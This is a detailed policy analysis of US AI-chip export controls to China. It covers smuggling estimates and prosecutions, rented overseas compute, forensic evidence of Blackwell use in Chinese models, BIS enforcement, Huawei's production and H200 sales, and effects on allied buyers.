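A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts all smuggling up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures smuggling in computing power, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. The central figure is about a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

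Epoch reached its estimate by two methods. The first adds up reported cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, discounts them because some allegations may be false, and then scales the total up to allow for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China, where reselling controlled chips is legal, by their typical sales. The two methods gave central figures of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both draw on some of the same news reports.

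The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that journalists and officials detect. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, and it is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the known cases account for 150,000 H100s that really reached China:

150,000 ÷ 80% = about 190,000

150,000 ÷ 25% = 600,000

150,000 ÷ 10% = 1.5 million

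The same evidence can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a still higher estimate. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The article divides this by each chip's rated power to get 1.5 million B200s, or about 2.1 million H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips would be much lower. SemiAnalysis hasn't published a chip count, so its figure is hard to compare with the others.

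| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware | "Recent years" | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

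The only figure for 2026 so far is an assumption. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, assumed smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000.

Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could also have an innocent explanation, because import records usually name the country where goods were made, while export records name their next destination. A Malaysian-made server shipped through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

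Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. That is a tiny number of chips, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, the users BIS most wants to keep from getting them.

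### The main prosecutions

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for particular shipments, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

| Case | Chips or servers | Value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, United States, March 2026 | About 80,000 chips, on Epoch AI's estimate | $2.5 billion sold to an Asian buyer, with $510 million specifically alleged to have reached China | Charged |
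| Three people, United States, March 2026 | 750 servers | About $170 million | Arrested |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Not given | Plea deal |
| Three people, Singapore, February 2025 | Not given | $390 million | Charged with fraud |
| Nine people, Taiwan | 130 servers with B300 chips, of which 74 reached China | Not given | Accused |

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the two American cases of March 2026. The defendants in the Supermicro case include Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company. The gap between the two dollar figures in that case affects the estimates above. The indictment suggests that the Asian buyer sent most of its servers on to China, but it gives an exact value only for shipments in April and May 2025. Epoch therefore allows for anything from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reaching China.

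Allegations involving Supermicro account for about half of the computing power in Epoch's list of known diversions. Another 40% is attributed to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. The total would fall a lot if either allegation turned out to be badly wrong, but if both are right, a handful of large buyers were responsible for most of the known diversion.

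The cases also weaken David Sacks's argument that smuggling is unlikely because server racks are heavy and easy to count. Il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente* recounts that Bloomberg has since found two Blackwell racks listed as collateral for loans from Chinese banks. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants deceived the servers' auditors. Counting racks is still useful at a large, well-known site, but the inspector has to be sure they are the ones the seller shipped.

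### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Until November 2026, much of this use was legal, or at least appeared to be.

The largest reported case involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion, were for its use, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. If they are B200s, the calculation is:

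36,000 × 36,000 = about 1.3 billion TPP

That is 108 times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

Other cases are less detailed. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia to build models in data centres there and planned to take the models home (Fortune, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used Nvidia GB300 systems in Thailand, but didn't say how many, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. American companies also rent computing to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* mentions a recent deal between Oracle and Tencent.

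No reliable public total exists for rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s at home and abroad, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It attributes most of that to chips made in China and chips rented abroad, and the rest to smuggling and legal imports. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s would be about 24% of ChinaTalk's total.

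Malaysia's imports give some idea of how many chips were available to rent. The country received about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, which cites Epoch. Some of those chips serve Malaysian, American and other customers, and smugglers may have taken others to China, so the figure isn't a count of chips rented to Chinese customers.

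The reaction to the November rule suggests that Chinese companies valued this access. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. An executive has reasons to exaggerate the harm from a foreign regulation, but he also has a reason to play it down to investors.

Large rentals should be easier to police than smuggling. A data centre with 36,000 chips has a known address, a very large electricity supply and contracts with its customers. Its owner will also need to buy more chips from Nvidia in a few years, whereas a smuggler needs none of these things once the chips have arrived.

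### What a model's weights can reveal about its chips

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify some of the chips used to create a model. Six of the open-weight models he tested, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, had patterns that matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS doesn't let Nvidia sell to China. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* explains the method in detail.

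Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip divides this work among many threads, which are small tasks that run in parallel, and a chip with more processing units uses more threads.

In DePue's simplified example, the first worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers, and into positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. Someone who knows the seed and the positions can therefore work out how many workers there were. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, have 132 processing units. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 systems have 152.

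Training changes most of the starting weights but can leave a few untouched, such as those reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that reproduced the untouched weights, then checked the best matches against weights he had kept out of the search.

The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the strongest. DePue ran the standard software on a real B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected. An H100 didn't reproduce them, but it did reproduce the surviving weights of DeepSeek's older V3 model, which the B300 could not. When he changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared.

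A search through trillions of combinations will find some matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations from the average expected by chance, and the weakest of his six results was 49 standard deviations from it. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used, and the results matched the developers' statements every time, according to Financial Express.

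The patterns could also have come from AMD's MI300X, another chip that BIS restricts. DePue reproduced them on an MI300X by leaving only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units active. Small differences in arithmetic let him rule out the AMD chip for V4-Flash, where 363 of the 377 values that distinguish the two makers' chips matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't rule it out for the other five models, but he considers it very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up its whole cluster in the same unusual way.

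The study makes a good case that the starting weights were created on Blackwell chips. It doesn't prove that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, because a developer can create the starting weights on one machine and train the model on others. Some news reports missed this distinction. The researchers wrote that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*) or whether anyone broke the law.

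The location of the chips used to train a model matters most for policy, but it can't be determined from the model's weights. A US official told Reuters early in 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If so, the chips were smuggled, and a limit on rented computing abroad wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek. Such a limit might have affected Moonshot, which allegedly used chips in Thailand.

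The study also needs more outside checking. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he hasn't named, confirmed his results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group has yet repeated all the tests on real chips. The method doesn't work on models with closed weights, and it found no pattern in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash. The method may work less often now that developers know about it.

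If V4-Flash was trained on Blackwell chips, DePue estimates that it took 1,000 to 1,500 of them six to eight weeks, though he isn't confident in this. A thousand B200s have 36 million TPP, three times the new limit on rentals, so renting them for this would now require a licence. At the bottom of his range, 250 chips have 9 million TPP, which is below the limit.

### How much checking can BIS do?

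In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls, according to CNAS. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though BIS had taken on the controls against Russia and on AI chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year, an increase of 64%.

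BIS's budget has to cover all of its work, on products from aircraft parts to chemicals. The agency had fewer than 600 staff in 2024 and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In the 2023 financial year it completed more than 1,500 end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. That was a record at the time, but it averages only about 30 checks a week worldwide, across all controlled products.

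Licensing has been under strain too. In August 2025 Reuters quoted an official saying the backlog of applications was the longest in more than three decades. The November 2026 rule will add more applications, many of them before the February 2027 deadline. If BIS can't keep up, officials will have to approve applications with little checking or leave honest buyers waiting.

More money for BIS would probably pay for itself. CNAS calculated that several of the smuggling deals reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which exceeds BIS's annual budget. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped bring in at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards suit this problem because diverting thousands of servers involves many employees, any of whom could report it.

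Foreign governments can help enforce the controls. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). That seizure was worth about as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS traced over three years. BIS's decision to consider a government's cooperation when it reviews licences makes sense, because American officers generally have to rely on Malaysian ones to open a crate in Malaysia.

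### Location verification

A chip that could prove where it was would reduce the need for inspection visits. CNAS recommended that chip designers add this feature through software, and that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of some export licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the time this takes sets a maximum distance:

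maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia:

300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. It is probably much closer to Singapore than that, because signals travel more slowly in cables and equipment adds delays.

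A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is in China, because the network may just be busy. A rule based on this method would have to require owners to produce a fast reply from each chip periodically, and BIS would investigate any chip without one. Even an incomplete system would help researchers, who now have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

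Nvidia has objected to some of the proposals, arguing in August 2025 that building secret access or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way to attack them. That is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but a weaker one against chips that only respond to location requests. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Honest owners could use it to prove that they comply, but smugglers will not install it.

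Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and pointed to American calls for tracking. A government in the Gulf or in India could share that worry. Designers can limit the problem by letting the chip send only its signed reply and nothing about the work it is doing. Secure data centres that aren't connected to the internet would need another check, such as an inspection.

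Location checks and rack counts don't show who is using the chips. For example, the 36,000 chips in Malaysia that ByteDance reportedly uses would pass every test.

### Which rules would have caught these cases?

The large diversions are the best evidence for licensing by destination. Epoch estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case had the computing power of 141,000 H100s, or about 2.2 billion TPP. That is nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let BIS license to a whole middle-group country over three years. The buyer would have needed validated status to get them, and BIS would have had to look at its data centres first.

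But most of that benefit comes from the licence application, and BIS can require one without setting a cap. It now does so for the five countries named in the November 2026 rule. Smugglers can get around a short list by routing shipments through other countries. Some of the shipments that C4ADS traced went through India, where a local buyer still needs no licence for an ordinary purchase. If diversion shifts to countries outside the list, the case for worldwide licensing gets stronger.

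Caps are much less effective against small shipments. The 50 that C4ADS traced were worth $268,000 on average, and the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have covered far larger purchases. Local customs officers and careful sellers are more likely to stop small shipments.

The evidence on rented computing favours customer checks over country caps. Caps would have limited how many chips a foreign data centre could buy, but a Chinese company could still have rented those chips. The weight-pattern study also fits best with customer checks, because its method identifies the developer but not where the training took place. If BIS finds Blackwell patterns in a company's new model, it can ask the data centres that serve that company whether the training happened there.

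Listing individual firms works best against the few buyers large enough to handle tens of thousands of chips, because replacing one means spending time and money to set up another company that Nvidia or Supermicro will supply on that scale. BIS can also act before a trial, as it did when it put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Asian buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. Listing works poorly against the dozens of small resellers that journalists have found in China, since a new one can open as soon as BIS names the last.

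## Does withholding chips slow China or speed up its own chip industry?

Smuggled and rented chips make up for only part of what Nvidia could sell to China openly. Supporters and opponents of the controls mostly agree that this leaves Chinese companies short of good chips, but they disagree about how the shortage affects China over the following years.

### Two claims about cause and effect

Supporters of the controls argue that a shortage of good chips forces Chinese developers to train smaller models or take longer to train them, and limits how many users they can serve once the models are finished.

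Opponents of the controls argue that when Washington blocks chip sales to China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In their view, those customers pay for research, find faults in the chips and write software for them. This protected-market claim also implies that if Washington allowed sales, Chinese companies would buy enough American chips to prevent this.

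Both claims could be right over different periods. Suppose, for illustration, that China makes the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year and that open sales would add another 500,000 a year. With those sales, Chinese output grows by 40% a year. The table shows China's total gain or loss in chips if the United States refuses to sell and Chinese output grows faster as a result.

| Years after the refusal | Output grows by 45% a year | Output grows by 60% a year |
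|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475,000 fewer | 400,000 fewer |
| 2 | 904,000 fewer | 600,000 fewer |
| 3 | 1.25 million fewer | 424,000 fewer |
| 4 | 1.46 million fewer | 432,000 more |
| 5 | 1.45 million fewer | 2.49 million more |

The answer therefore depends on how much withholding chips adds to the growth of China's own chip industry, and on how much the next three years matter compared with the years after them. The extra growth will be small if Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill.

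### Chinese output and the home market

Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, has more orders than it can fill. It expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. About 750,000 of them would be from its new Ascend 950 line, far fewer than customers want.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI-chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based partly on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The price of the Ascend 950PR, the first chip in the line, had reportedly risen about 20% because of demand. At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters and admitted that supply couldn't keep up, according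 to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Chinese companies' share of their home market is harder to determine. Jensen Huang said in the spring that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) said Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the AI server market.

Huang's figure of zero was out of date within months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia was briefly selling about 80% as much as Huawei by value. A share of new sales also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle or rent.

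The best evidence that Huawei is gaining software support as well as revenue is DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips and programming tools, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba and Tencent were offering the model to their cloud customers within hours. Huang warned that export controls would push Chinese developers to write for other companies' chips, as DeepSeek has done.

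But the weight patterns described earlier suggest that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting weights on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it also trained the model on them, then the shift to Huawei covers running DeepSeek's models but not all of the harder job of training them.

### Lithography and high-bandwidth memory

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China can't buy. Huawei's main manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. Each exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese competitor does with a comparable process.

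Chinese manufacturers want to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網. SMIC's total capacity is a poor measure of progress towards this ambitious target. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up roughly 10% in a year. But that total counts wafers in eight-inch equivalents, and most of the capacity is for older kinds of chip. Advanced wafers are 12 inches across, with 2.25 times the area, so 30,000 of them would make up only about 6% of SMIC's total.

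Estimates of how long the bottleneck will last vary widely. Analysts cited by the Taiwanese article think China needs its own EUV machines to stop depending on foreign technology, and that matching today's machines would take at least ten years and perhaps fifty. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones. He sees manufacturing capacity as the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and expects it to ease considerably within five years. The two views are partly compatible, because China could make many more chips with its older machines, at a higher cost, long before it has an EUV machine.

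Memory is the other bottleneck. The December 2024 rule restricted China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory, and SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that a shortage would hold Huawei back once its stockpile ran out. Huawei announced the same month that it would use memory of its own design. The planned bandwidth for its 950PR chip was 1,600 GB/s, a third of the H200's. At that speed, the chip could read a 70-gigabyte model's weights about 23 times a second, compared with 69 for an H200.

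Huawei designed the 950PR around this weakness. The chip is meant for recommender systems and for the first stage of answering a user, when a model processes the whole question at once and memory speed matters less. A version for training, with faster memory, was due at the end of 2026.

The bottlenecks weaken the protected-market claim in the short term. If Huawei can sell every chip that SMIC makes for it, an H200 sold to Alibaba doesn't take a sale from Huawei this year. Nvidia's sales could still discourage investment in factories that will open in 2029, or slow the move to Huawei's software. The shortages of machines and memory come partly from separate American controls, which Washington could keep while allowing more chip sales.

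### How far behind is China?

The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and expects China to still be far behind in 2030.

Other estimates cover different sets of chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s on its own territory at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total.

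All these figures measure how fast chips could run in theory. 聯合新聞網 puts Nvidia's best chip at about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, but even a chip with the same rated speed does less useful work if its software is immature or it spends much of its time waiting for data. The totals therefore probably overstate China's usable computing power. They also understate what a Chinese developer could achieve, because training one very good model doesn't require most of a country's chips.

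Chinese models are closer to American ones than one might expect from the gap in computing power. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The calculation combines scores on many benchmarks, which developers can partly train for. It also averages over past years, so it doesn't measure the gap as of November 2026.

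The seven-month lag reflects what Chinese companies could do under leaky controls, so it doesn't prove that the controls have failed or show how those companies would do on Chinese chips alone. Chinese developers have rented and smuggled American chips, and American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The lag also leaves out deployment, because a company can have an excellent model and too few chips to offer it to everyone who wants it.

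Global Times cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and new limits on distillation could widen the gap between US and Chinese AI through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that he also expected the gap between the top models to last for some time, and mentioned the high cost of large training clusters. He thought China could still match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap.

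Where China gets its computing power matters more for the November 2026 rule than how much it has. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented abroad and another 7% smuggled, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the United States stopped both completely, China would lose about 40% of the expected total, and the other 60% would have to grow by two-thirds to make up for it. That could happen, since Huawei doubled its shipments in a year, but Chinese companies had presumably planned to use Huawei's chips in addition to the rented and smuggled ones.

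### What happened to the H200s

President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China created a rough test of both claims. Two days later, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Business Day, reported that both companies had asked Nvidia about buying the chip and wanted to place large orders if Beijing agreed. Sources said no Chinese chip could match it for training, while domestic chips were better suited to inference, or running a finished model.

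H200s were in short supply at first because Nvidia had moved most of its production to newer chips. The company planned to begin by shipping 40,000 to 80,000 from stock and add capacity later, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

Washington then approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026)). Some went to companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military. Reuters reported that ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy H200s.

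Most of the H200s never reached their customers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that, in early November, two people told Reuters about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, to be used for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

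The table compares these quantities with Huawei's plans. It uses Huawei's announced speed for the Ascend 950, which gives the chip a TPP of about 8,000.

| Chips | Number | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200s reported to be in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 9.5 billion |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | Less than 3.2 billion |
| H200s received by each of several companies | About 10,000 | 0.16 billion |
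| Ascend 950s that Huawei plans to make in 2026 | About 750,000 | 6 billion |

If the report is right, Beijing was holding back about 1.6 times as much computing power as Huawei's whole planned output of its newest chips for the year.

Nvidia's accounts give a firmer but smaller figure of $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed products from the Hopper generation, not just the H200. It was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned that quarter, a total reported in Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

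The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At a hypothetical $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, six times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or may still own some of the chips. The two anonymous sources may also have overestimated the size of the stockpile.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. He returned as chief executive on 23 November, after President Trump lobbied for him, and may resume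 the shipments.

### What the H200 sales show about each claim

The result is evidence against the second part of the protected-market claim, that American sales would keep Chinese companies on American chips. Beijing was keeping the H200s in Hong Kong out of the mainland. The chips had already left the factory and been through the American system, so neither Nvidia's capacity nor Washington's permission was holding them back. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also said that China had largely refused H200s before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

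Beijing can protect Huawei's market whether or not Washington allows exports. In December 2025 Chinese regulators considered making each company buy a set proportion of domestic chips along with its H200s. Deputy Prime Minister Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

Supporters of sales can reply that the test came too late. By then Washington had spent three years cutting off one chip after another, and Beijing might have let its companies buy from Nvidia if the 2022 controls had never happened. Tactless American remarks may also have made Beijing less willing to allow purchases. 聯合新聞網 reports that senior Chinese officials felt insulted when Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip would keep it dependent, and that regulators then privately told companies to stop buying.

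That reply is a plausible account of the past, but it doesn't support selling chips now. Washington can't undo the 2022 controls, and Beijing has no reason to believe that the next administration will keep selling.

The evidence for the shortage claim is better. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if a Huawei server could do the same work. But costlier memory and other parts may explain some of the increase, and Beijing's own limits also push prices up. The price shows that good chips are scarce in China, but not how much of the scarcity US controls cause.

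ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules allow in China. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI-chip revenue for the year. Chinese companies would clearly still buy huge quantities from Nvidia if their government let them. If Beijing allows the cards in, their sales could provide better evidence than the H200s did of whether American sales take business from Huawei, because weaker chips compete more directly with Huawei's.

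Beijing's reported policy on the H200 weakens the case for sales. If China imports American chips for training and keeps inference for Huawei, the imports ease its worst shortage without taking away the customers Huawei most needs. The United States would then get some revenue but little of the Chinese dependence on American chips that supporters of sales hope for. Some Chinese companies had planned to use H200s for inference too, though, and Ma Jihua, another Chinese analyst, told Global Times that they would have to change their plans. He thought a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

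The episode can't show how much faster Huawei has grown because of American controls. That would require a comparison with a China that faced no controls, and less than a year of interrupted sales is too short to affect chip designs and factories that take several years to complete. The halt of 17 November is even harder to interpret because it came a day after the Commerce Department announced its new rule, a week after Huang resigned and shortly after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The $2.4 billion in sales and the reported stockpile came before those events, so they are better evidence of Beijing's policy than the halt.

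### China's response to the November 2026 rule

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new limits on rented computing would probably slow the development of the company's next model. But its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, didn't expect much harm to cloud revenue, because the cloud business mainly runs finished models and Tencent could now do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). Lau also expected the rule to speed up the development of Chinese chips.

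Tencent therefore expects both a shortage of chips for training now and a stronger Chinese supply later. A lack of money isn't holding the company back, since it spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on capital investment in the September quarter, as much as Huawei expected to earn from AI chips all year.

The Chinese government objected at once. On 17 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule typical economic coercion (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

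Beijing has since been cautious. Xi Jinping warmly welcomed President Trump to Shenzhen on 18 November, and China called their talks the next day "positive and constructive", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry was still protesting against the rule, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, but it had announced no countermeasure against the rule.

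In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire, but extended it instead. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and defence companies use, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

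The extension kept only part of the trade open. China still requires licences for these minerals and bans sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explained in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing has also shown that it can act quickly. In August 2026 it responded to a series of American trade restrictions by tightening controls on drone parts bound for the United States and blacklisting several American organisations, all on the same day (Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026)).

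Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but that it still had "many options". The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The suspension of the minerals ban expires on 27 January, three weeks before foreign data centres need licences to keep serving their large Chinese customers.

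## How allies and other buyers are affected

The controls target China, but every version since January 2025 has also changed what companies in friendly countries can buy. In less than two years, buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil have gone from a national cap that BIS never enforced, to unrestricted purchases, to a licence requirement for every chip.

### Eight countries under three policies

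The table shows what a local company needed in order to buy H100s or H200s for its own data centre. It covers only companies with no parent in a restricted country and no large Chinese customers.

| Country | Diffusion Rule, as written | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No limit after a one-time certificate | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | Licence above small orders, with a national cap of about 50,000 H100s | No licence | No licence |
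| India | Same as Poland | No licence | No licence |
| Israel | Same as Poland | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | Same as Poland | No licence | Licence for any quantity |
| Singapore | Same as Poland | No licence | Licence for any quantity |
| Brazil | Same as Poland | No licence | Licence for any quantity |
| United Arab Emirates | Same as Poland | Licence, but none for approved buyers from July 2026 | No licence for approved buyers |

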